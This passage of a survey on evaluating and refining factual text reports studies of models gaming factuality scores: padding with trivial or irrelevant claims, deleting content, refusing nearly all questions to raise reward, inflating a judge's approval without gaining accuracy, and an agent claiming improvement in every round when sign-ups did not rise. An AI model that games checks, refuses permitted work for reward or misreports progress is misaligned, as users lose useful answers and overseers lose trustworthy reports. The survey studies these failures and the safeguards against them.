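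|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Deletion | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Padding | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

Under F1@K, deletion ties with repair when $K$ is small, and padding easily scores highest when $K$ is large. The repaired text ranks first on its own only at $K = 4$, because it happens to contain four claims. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the common claim that a text scores high on F1@K only if it is both highly factual and sufficiently detailed. This overstates what the metric measures, since it counts trivial claims such as "Curie had parents" as detail.

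The choice of $K$ can also affect whether a difference between methods is statistically significant. When Amatya and colleagues compared ways of training models for factuality, one method had a small but statistically significant lead on biographies at $K = 20$, but the lead was no longer significant at $K = 23$.

A loop that accepts any revision with higher precision, as FACTCORRECTOR does, would accept a revision that corrects a false claim, one that deletes it, and one that keeps it but pads the text with true claims. It would also accept a revision that hedges the false claim if its evaluator skipped the hedged claim.

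### Trivial and repeated claims

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained models to pad their text to see how far this could raise a factuality score. They wrote a few sample biographies made of obvious statements, and a few that repeated an easy fact in different words. They had Mistral 7B imitate these samples to produce training texts about other people, then trained Mistral 7B and GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, on those texts.

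The table gives factual precision on biographies. The last column uses the paper's remedy, also called CORE.

| Model and style | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 scored 28 points higher on factuality when it stated obvious facts than Mistral did with ordinary biographies. Repetition raised GPT-2's score much less, probably because a model has to produce a true fact about someone before it can repeat it.

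The same paper includes an experiment similar to the padded Curie draft. The researchers took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported claims false and appended sentences from the trained models. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the clean ones.

CORE works between splitting and checking. It selects a set of claims in which no claim entails another, which removes repetitions. Among the possible sets, it picks the one with the highest total weight, where a claim $c$ has the weight

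$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid \text{what is obvious about the subject})$$

The user or a language model lists the obvious statements, such as "she is a person", and a small classifier estimates each claim's probability. If the classifier gives "Curie was once alive" a probability of 0.99, its weight is about 0.01. If it gives "Curie was born in Warsaw" a probability of 0.05, the weight is about 3. CORE drops claims whose weight is close to zero, so the padded Curie draft would return to a precision of 3/5.

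CORE's selection also keeps a text from earning credit by listing every possible answer. A text that says a coin landed heads and also that it landed tails would normally get half credit. CORE keeps the combined statement, which is false, and gives no credit.

With the CORE filter, the corrupted biographies never outscored the clean ones. But CORE can also lower the scores of ordinary answers. On medical questions, the score for Mistral's ordinary answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%, although the score for its trivial ones fell much further, from 83.6% to 4.2%.

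### Phrases without factual content

Some older evaluators also gave higher scores to text that made no claim about the subject. Ramprasad and Wallace built a short phrase from word pairs that were unusually common in high-scoring summaries. They also tried a sentence asserting that the summary agreed with its source.

Four evaluators scored empty phrases more than 0.2 higher than actual summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1. They were SummaC-Conv, which tests entailment, and the specialised models UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Adding an empty phrase to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15. Correcting a factual error raised scores by about as much, except with SummaC-Conv, whose score didn't rise at all when people corrected errors. The phrases barely affected the scores from GPT-4o-mini, which was prompted to judge consistency directly.

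Appending random sentences from the source document to an inaccurate summary also raised most evaluators' scores, often by as much as correcting the inaccuracy did. QuestEval and GPT-4o-mini were the exceptions.

Most recent loops use prompted language models as evaluators, so the trick with empty phrases is largely a problem of the past, although *The Wisdom of the Loudest* still used MiniCheck in 2026. A reviser is also unlikely to find such a phrase in two or three rounds of feedback. Training is more likely to find such weaknesses because the model tries thousands of answers and learns from those that score best.

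### What models learn when the score is the reward

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used VeriScore to reward Llama 3.1 8B during training. In an early experiment, they asked the model who Leon Wildes was. It described him as an immigration attorney, wrote that details of his work were hard to find, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

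They tried adding two terms to the reward to prevent this. For an answer with $S$ supported claims out of $n$, the full reward is

$$\frac{S}{n+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu R$$

The first term is close to factual precision, and the second rewards detail. $R$ is meant to keep the answer relevant and useful. It is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much the added terms count.

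The figures in the table are averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the untrained model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
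| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The reward for precision and detail produced the highest precision but the least preferred answers, although anyone who saw only the first two columns would have chosen it. When the researchers read those answers, they found many true, general statements that had little to do with the question.

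None of these rewards made the answers less detailed, although the paper warns that rewarding precision tends to do so. The "+1" in the first term may be part of the reason. An answer whose only claim is supported gets 1/2, while an answer with 50 claims, all supported, gets 50/51, so the term favours longer answers even when precision is perfect. In the same study, training the model to imitate its own most precise answers did reduce detail, from 23.5 supported claims to 17.5.

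In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), training Qwen3-8B on VeriScore reduced the share of false claims in its long answers from 61.9% to 40.6%, but also lowered its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 54.7 to 42.2. The model had learned to add irrelevant facts and to replace details with broad statements that were almost certainly true.

Amatya and colleagues repeated the training by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues on a smaller scale. They call a supported but irrelevant claim "filler". When they asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model replied that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the precision term.

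Filler was common in the long answers of all the models tested. Removing it lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general factual questions. These drops are upper limits, because human annotators agreed with only 55% of the filter's decisions to label a claim irrelevant. The untrained model lost about as much precision as the trained ones, so training didn't cause the filler in these runs. But the reward rose with the number of filler claims, so it didn't discourage filler either.

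They also found no measurable benefit from the relevance term, which had raised the win rate by 11 points in the original study. They trained for about a tenth as long, so the term may need longer training to have an effect. It also adds at most 0.1 to the reward, which is small compared with the 0.93 for an answer about the wrong subject.

### Refusing to answer

A model can also improve its score by answering less. KnowRL, another method that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward for answering is

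$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$$

which exceeds 1 only when $p$ is above two-thirds. On hard questions, a model that follows this reward should nearly always refuse.

The released KnowRL model scored higher after training because it refused to answer more often. On 500 factual questions, its refusal rate rose from 10.2% to 93.0%. Its accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but only because the measure leaves out refusals. The number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

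A third method, FAITH, learned to give extremely short answers. Its biographies averaged 3 words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. FAITH had the highest precision of any method on biographies, but its F1@20 was only 0.04.

### Measures that are harder to satisfy

Chen, Asai and colleagues replaced VeriScore with an all-or-nothing reward. A language model compares each answer with the retrieved documents, and the answer gets 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. Adding true statements can't make up for an error, so the padded Curie draft would get 0.

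This reward reduced the share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers to 37.5%, lower than with VeriScore, and the model's AlpacaEval score stayed almost unchanged at 53.9. A very short answer can still get the maximum reward, and the model learned to write very short answers when the researchers weakened the penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. A refinement loop has no such penalty, but it could require each revision to preserve most of the draft, as MEDICO does.

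The all-or-nothing rule is less practical for long reports. A revision that fixes nine of ten errors would still score 0, so a loop using the rule to compare versions would discard it.

Benchmark designers have tried to prevent evasive answers more directly. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a language model first judges whether an answer properly addresses the request. If the answer doesn't, it counts as inaccurate even if everything in it is true. This check would catch the biography of Diego Suarez, but probably not the Curie draft with her chemistry prize removed, because that draft is still a biography of Curie.

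To detect a missing fact, an evaluator needs information about which facts matter. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) tested this with answers to 6,733 questions. They used GPT-4o to make two damaged versions of each answer, one that left out the most important information and one that made it false. For example, a damaged answer to "How many planets are in the solar system?" might list all the planets without giving the number, or give the number as nine.

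Their remedy, VITAL, has a language model label each claim by its importance to the question and scores only the vital claims. It measures recall by checking the answer against a list of vital facts from source documents. The table gives the results for questions with a single right answer.

| Measure | Normal answer | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary precision | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
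| Precision on vital claims | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Ordinary recall | 27.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Recall of vital facts | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

Removing the key fact had no visible effect on either kind of precision, but recall of vital facts fell by almost half. The drop was smaller for open-ended requests such as biographies, from 40.9% to 29.9%. This is partly because it is less clear which facts are vital in those answers, for example whether Curie's birthplace matters as much as her prizes.

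*Beyond Precision* (2026) also measures recall against facts from documents that a search retrieves for the question. This replaces the arbitrary target $K$ with a list of facts the answer should cover.

For the Curie draft, suppose the list contains four facts: her birthplace, her birth year and her two prizes with their years. These measures then give the following results:

| Measure | Repair | Deletion | Padding |
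|---|---|---|---|
| Precision after removing trivial claims | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| No contradicted claim | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Share of the four facts covered correctly | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Precision alone does not separate repair from deletion, and coverage alone does not separate deletion from padding, but using both measures separates all three. The list of facts used to measure coverage would have to stay out of the feedback, as with any marking checklist.

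*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues that a list of independent yes-or-no checks can't represent the order or grouping of facts. An account of Curie's life could include every fact on the list and still put the chemistry prize before the physics prize.

### When leaving something out is the right choice

Removing claims that nobody could verify can make a text shorter or vaguer, so these changes aren't necessarily a way of gaming the score. One way to tell the difference is to count how many correct claims remain.

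After the all-or-nothing training, Qwen3-8B's biographies averaged 13.6 claims, down from 30.0. The average number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims it dropped had been wrong or unsupported. The model also declined to answer 55% of the short factual questions in PopQA. When the researchers made it guess, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so it could still answer about as many questions correctly. KnowRL's released model, by contrast, lost seven of its nine correct answers.

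Vagueness is harder to judge because the score counts vague and precise claims equally. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes vague answers as "not necessarily bad" and had people rate how detailed the texts were, since counting claims doesn't measure how informative they are.

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, make an answer only as vague as the model's uncertainty requires. They ask a model the same question many times and group the different answers. Starting with the most common answer, they add similar ones and write a claim that covers them all. They use questions with known answers to find how broad the claims must be to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. If a model's answers about Curie's chemistry prize ranged from 1910 to 1912, it could write that she won it in the early 1910s, which is true and still informative.

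With this method, a model with 7 billion parameters was more accurate than GPT-4o on a difficult set of factual questions. The scoring deliberately didn't penalise general answers, so the smaller model didn't necessarily know more.

If a reviser has only conflicting dates for the chemistry prize, "the early 1910s" is a sensible correction. But if the feedback includes the date from the Nobel website, the reviser should write 1911, even though the vaguer version would get the same score.

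## What happens when the writer and the evaluator share the same errors

Evaluators misjudge some claims, and these errors do the most harm when the writer makes them too. If both models learned that Marie Curie won her Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910, the evaluator will accept that year in the draft and may flag the correct one, 1911.

Repeated rounds make the problem worse, because the loop retries rejected claims and leaves accepted ones alone. Suppose the evaluator accepts every correct version of a difficult claim, and each attempt has a 30% chance of being correct, a 50% chance of containing an error that the evaluator catches, and a 20% chance of containing one that it misses.

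| | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% | 45% | 52.5% | 60% |
| Wrong but accepted | 20% | 30% | 35% | 40% |
| Still rejected | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 0% |

The loop keeps changing each claim until it is either correct or wrong in a way that the evaluator can't detect. Every claim eventually passes, and 40% of them are wrong, even though nobody trained the reviser to deceive the evaluator. If the evaluator missed only a tenth of the errors, 19% of these claims would still be wrong.

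### How often models make the same mistakes

Using a different model as the evaluator helps only if the two models make different mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how much models' errors overlap by having them pick the better of two answers from a dataset with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones.

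Suppose two judges are each wrong on 8% of items. With unrelated errors, both would be wrong on 0.64% of items. With a correlation of 0.56, the share is

$$0.08^2 + 0.56 \times 0.08 \times 0.92 \approx 0.048$$

or 4.8%. When one judge is wrong, the other is wrong too in about 60% of cases.

Hossain and colleagues also convert the average correlation $\rho$ among $n$ judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

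$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

The three strong judges count as 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21 and count as 3.5. The formula describes how much the votes overlap but doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. A mixed panel of eleven strong and weak judges counts as 3.8, but its majority vote was 91.5% accurate, slightly below the 93.3% of the three strong judges.

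Choosing a model from another company made little difference in this test. Strong models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found that models from the same developer shared more errors. Both studies found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

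In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks, including mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. Models improved accuracy more when they checked answers from another model family than when they checked their own. Models that solved the problems better were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. An evaluator from a different family is therefore probably worth using, although its agreement with the writer is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

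A model can sometimes recognise a fact that it can't state. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it, so a self-check could catch some errors in a draft. But when further training replaced an answer with a new one, the models wrote the new answer and confirmed both the old and the new. An evaluator with this flaw would accept a draft that named either the current minister or the previous one.

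Models also overlook errors in their own output that they would correct in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls this a blind spot and measures it by presenting the same error both ways. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across the models tested and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The main difficulty seems to be finding the error rather than accepting the correction. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) offered four mid-tier models edits that a program had confirmed as valid. The models rejected 15.3% of the edits to their own drafts, while other models rejected 20.4% of the same edits, a difference that could be due to chance. The edits fixed problems such as a missing keyword, so factual corrections might turn out differently.

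### When the judge's score rises and quality doesn't

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) were the first to demonstrate this clearly with human graders. They used one model as both writer and judge to revise 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. In each of five rounds, the judge commented on the essay and gave it scores from 1 to 10, and the writer rewrote it. Then 23 people graded the versions by the same criteria, with three graders for each.

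When GPT-3.5 was the judge, its scores climbed well above the human scores, which stalled and then fell in the last round. Only the human and model scores for grammar kept rising together. When GPT-4 was the judge, it also scored the essays too generously, but the human scores rose in the later rounds.

Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the author and judge could each see. When both saw the same history, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and more so with three shared rounds than with one. When they saw different amounts of history, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but with only 23 essays in each condition, a smaller gap could easily have gone undetected.

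The paper suggests that author and judge rely on the same shortcuts because they are the same model. That can't be the whole explanation, because a separate GPT-3.5 judge that was given one essay at a time produced scores close to the human ones, so the shared conversation seems to have mattered too. The experiment measured writing quality and didn't check any facts.

*Pride and Prejudice* (2024) found that models' bias towards their own output similarly grew over rounds of self-critique. Feedback from an evaluator with access to a reference text reduced the bias.

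Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite convert images of tables into HTML. The same model then criticised and revised its output seven times. A program measured the accuracy of each version exactly by comparing it with the correct HTML, which was never given to the model.

On 476 financial tables, the loop lowered the average similarity to the correct markup from 0.792 to 0.772. It made 41.6% of the tables worse and improved 23.9%. On 272 tables from other documents, the gains and losses cancelled out.

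The judge couldn't identify the better versions either. Choosing the truly best of the eight versions of each financial table would have raised the average by 0.019, but the versions the judge scored highest were worse on average than the first versions. Judges based on GPT and Claude models also picked versions that were worse on average than the first.

Some of the damage came from a preference shared by the judge and the reviser. The judge objected to row labels that were in the right place according to the dataset, and the reviser turned them into merged headings. But on 99 tables that Kim ran both ways, a plain request to improve the output did as much damage as the detailed criticism. In a later run on all 476 tables, the plain request lowered the average by only 0.003, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

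### Judges without a reference answer

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied what happens when a model trains on the approval of a judge that has no reference answer. In the main test, Qwen3-4B wrote several answers to each school mathematics problem from GSM8K and judged them, and training then made the accepted answers more likely. Zhou required a short answer format that left little room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low.

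Rewarding answers that the judge accepted raised its acceptance rate from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the acceptance rate didn't inflate, so rewarding the judge's approval caused the inflation.

Zhou then showed the answers to other judges. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each one accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
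|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

The last row comes from the most favourable of three runs, which averaged 65% after training. If the three judges had erred independently, they would all have accepted 24% of the wrong answers before training and 47% after, based on multiplying their individual rates. Shared errors therefore account for much of the panel's weakness before training. After training, each judge was so lenient that the panel would have accepted nearly half of the wrong answers even if their errors had been independent.

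The largest possible gap between a judge's pass rate and the true accuracy follows from simple arithmetic. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are correct, $h$ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The pass rate is

$$p = ah + (1-a)f$$

Subtracting the accuracy gives

$$p - a = (1-a)f - a(1-h)$$

The right side is largest when the judge accepts everything, so that $f = h = 1$. The gap therefore cannot exceed $1-a$, the share of answers that are wrong. How close it comes to that limit depends on the judge and on how strongly the training or selection optimizes for the judge's approval.

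| Test with Qwen3-4B | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, short format | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics, full reasoning | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.89 | 0.11 | −0.04 |

TruthfulQA, the only factual test here, consists of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The judge's pass rate didn't inflate on it and ended slightly below the true accuracy. This is mildly reassuring, but the model already answered 89% of the questions truthfully, so there was little room for inflation. There is far more room in a biography of an obscure person, where most claims may be wrong.

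### What carries over to revising text

A refinement loop doesn't train the reviser, but selection alone can still widen the gap between the evaluator's scores and actual correctness. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and kept the one the model itself judged best. Compared with taking a single program, this raised the true pass rate only from 27% to 29%, while the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate grew from 20 to 59 percentage points.

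A loop that keeps the best-scoring revision also selects by score, but usually from two to five versions instead of 16, so its score will probably inflate less than the scores in these experiments. Loops that train a model on revised text, such as the one built around FenCE, optimize much more strongly for the evaluator's score.

The accuracy of a text, $a$, is the share of its claims that are correct. If 90 of 100 claims are correct and the evaluator accepts all 100, its score overstates accuracy by 10 points. Accuracy barely changed in Zhou's training runs, but revision can lower it. If the evaluator wrongly flags five correct claims and the reviser replaces them with errors that the evaluator accepts, only 85 claims remain correct and the gap can grow to 15 points.

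These results apply most directly to self-critique and to claims for which a search finds nothing useful. An evaluator that reads a good source has something close to a reference answer. But it can still misread the source, and then the same arithmetic applies to the errors it misses.

### Loops in practical use

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of loops that revised the instructions for AI agents that review contracts and code. A model proposed changes, a judge model scored the results, and the loop kept changes that raised the score. In one case, the new instructions made the agent explain its findings in wording the judge scored higher. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

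An error in the reference labels did more direct harm. One label wrongly marked a contract as acceptable even though it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent had correctly flagged the omission, but the loop deleted the agent's tax rules to make its output match the label.

Tuning a judge can mislead in the same way. Wahi adjusted a judge of code quality until its scores matched the reference scores for 80% of a 15-item tuning set, but it matched only 51.9% on the full set of 54 items. If the 54 include the tuning items, the judge matched just 16 of the other 39, or 41%. People had scored only 15 of the 54 items and a model had scored the rest, so some of the drop may come from the labels. Tuning a fact-checker's prompt on a few annotated biographies could also make it look more accurate than it is.

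In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) let an agent edit a website to attract more sign-ups. A simulator that the agent couldn't access counted how many artificial users signed up after each change. The agent reported an improvement in all 54 rounds, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them.

The experiment compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change, with three runs of six rounds for each. The site started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

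| What decided | Accepted changes that didn't help | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 10 of 18 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the files and the edits | 4 of 9 | 86.7 |
| The simulator's count | 0 of 8 | 113.0 |

The zero in the last row is true by definition, because the simulator accepted only changes that raised its own count. The stronger model's errors are more informative. It accepted four harmful changes and rejected three of the eight that helped. It could read everything on the site, but nothing there showed how users would respond.

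In a second task, the site had to meet five requirements that anyone could check by reading it, such as having a form and 40 to 80 words of text. The same judge then accepted no useless changes. The pilot is small, but its result makes sense for factual prose too. A judge can check whether a draft contains three sentences just by reading it, but not whether Curie won her prize in 1910.

### Separate histories

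The easiest safeguard is to start a new conversation for the evaluator. This removes the earlier exchange that seems to have inflated scores in the essay experiment, but the evaluator still has the same parameters and any false facts stored in them.

Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review*, using Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts. Each had five planted errors, one of them factual. F1 here combines the share of planted errors the reviewer found with the share of its objections that were correct.

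| Review | F1 | Factual errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| New session with only the text | 28.6% | 48% |
| New session with the text and the original request | 23.8% | 41% |
| One review in the original session | 27.1% | 50% |
| Second review in the original session | 21.7% | 40% |

A review in a new session clearly worked better than a second review in the original session. It didn't clearly work better than a single review in the original session, and it caught no more factual errors. So separate sessions are worth using in loops with several rounds, but they probably do little to correct facts the model has wrong.

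### Committing to an answer first

Zhou addressed this by making the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the one under review. Qwen3-4B accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when the prompt told it to recompute the answer, but 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first. It could see the answer under review in both cases.

The method works because the judge accepts a wrong answer only if it independently reaches the same one. The judge got about 7% of those questions wrong, so it can't accept wrong answers more often than that. Using the method as a training signal also prevented the inflation that the ordinary judge had caused.

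Committing first works only when the judge can solve the problem. On the coding problems, it reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

The same problem arises when a model recalls facts from memory. Suppose a model gives the wrong year for 10 of 100 prizes and would repeat 8 of those wrong years if asked again. As its own evaluator, it would accept 8 of its 10 errors, even if it committed to its own answer before seeing the writer's. This can't be inferred from its overall accuracy of 90%, because the evaluator's accuracy matters only on the questions that the writer got wrong.

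*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced an early method for checking factual answers, in which the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test it, answers them and revises the draft. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, tried this on chemical facts and found no improvement in any category. If the evaluator looks the answer up, it is still sensible to have it state what the source gives before it compares that with the draft.

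Asking a judge to give its reasons before its score is a milder form of commitment. In Wahi's code-quality test, this change alone raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9%, after four rounds of rewriting the scoring criteria had produced no gain.

### Outside evidence

Polat and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that checking factual claims against databases reduces errors. Their program extracted chemical formulas and other values from models' answers and looked them up. When a value didn't match, the program gave the model the correct one and asked for a revision. The share of stated formulas that were wrong fell from 22% to 4%.

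| Model | Wrong formulas before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20% | 2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 1% |

The changes for Claude and GPT-5.5 were too small to distinguish from chance, and GPT-5.5 had almost nothing to correct. Self-critique without a database changed the error rate for formulas by at most one percentage point, but it raised the error rate for formation energies (the energy needed to form a compound from its elements) from 31% to 38%.

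The models corrected 80% to 97% of the errors that the program flagged. The program flagged 19% to 94% of errors, depending on the kind of value. For formation energies, a second detector that looked for disagreement between repeated answers raised the share of errors flagged from 19% to about 94%, but the answers became no more accurate. The detector could not supply the correct value, and it also flagged most of the correct answers.

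Outside evidence can also be unsuitable for checking an answer. The program initially flagged 116 values for band gap, a property that determines how a material conducts electricity. In 107 cases, the model had given a correct experimental value, while the database held a calculated value, which tends to be lower. Revising those answers to match the database would have made them worse. The same could happen with a biography if one source gives the date an award was announced and another gives the date of the ceremony.

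### Mechanical checks that overrule the judge

In Wahi's later loops, a program can reject a change that the judge approved, and the judge can't override the rejection. The program checks simple things, such as the number of edits and whether the output still has the required format. The loop also reruns the tests after each change and undoes any change that lowers the pass rate.

Over about 50 rounds, these checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of them had passed both the format checks and the judge but lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%, so the judge's approval was unreliable. Wahi didn't run the same loops without these checks, so their total benefit is unknown.

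For factual prose, a program could check that quotations match their sources word for word, that every link comes from the retrieved evidence, and that a revision keeps the names and dates the evaluator marked as supported. Such checks can't replace judgment about meaning, and they can fail because of formatting. Polat and colleagues' program missed nearly all of Claude Haiku 4.5's wrong formulas because it couldn't parse their formatting.

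Telling the reviser to preserve the text is a weaker safeguard, since the model may not comply. In Kim's experiment, an instruction to keep the existing structure unless the image clearly contradicted it cut severe losses on financial tables from 17 of 476 to 4, but didn't raise average accuracy. That comparison didn't include the judge's feedback. In a smaller test that did, the instruction prevented losses less reliably.

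### Held-out checks and human audits

The hidden answers in Zhou's experiments and the correct markup in Kim's served as held-out checks, and without them both loops would have looked successful or at least harmless. FACTCORRECTOR's main results have no such check because its evaluator also scored the final text. A loop for factual prose could add a second evaluator with a different model and search engine, but strong models make many of the same errors, which limits how much this helps, so labels from people who have read the sources are a better check.

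A small set of labels is enough to reveal a large problem but not to confirm a small gain. If people check 100 claims and find 90% correct, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, compared with about 2 for 1,000 claims. Most of Wahi's held-out sets had only four to eight cases, so a single case moved the result by 12 to 25 points. On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for tuning and by 10.5 on the 19 held out, which is reasonable evidence of a real improvement.

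The loop must never receive the details of the held-out results, which is why Wahi kept only the overall pass rate. Even the pass rate stops being independent if someone repeatedly uses it to choose the best version, so a final comparison needs fresh texts.

Wahi also adds test cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score means something has gone wrong. On one set of 47 contract questions, agents scored 100% when they cheated and 68.1% when they couldn't. A fact-checking loop could include claims about invented people for the same purpose, since an evaluator that marks such claims as supported must be wrong.

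Hossain and colleagues used 100 human-labelled examples from each of eight factuality datasets to choose how to combine several judges' votes. A plain majority vote beat more elaborate rules every time. The labels are still useful for estimating how often the judges are wrong on the same example, which is impossible from the votes alone.

Human auditors also make errors, as the specialists who helped build DeepFact did when they worked alone, so auditors need the source passages. They should also not know which version is the revision. Pan and colleagues took a similar precaution by never showing a grader two versions from the same series of revisions.
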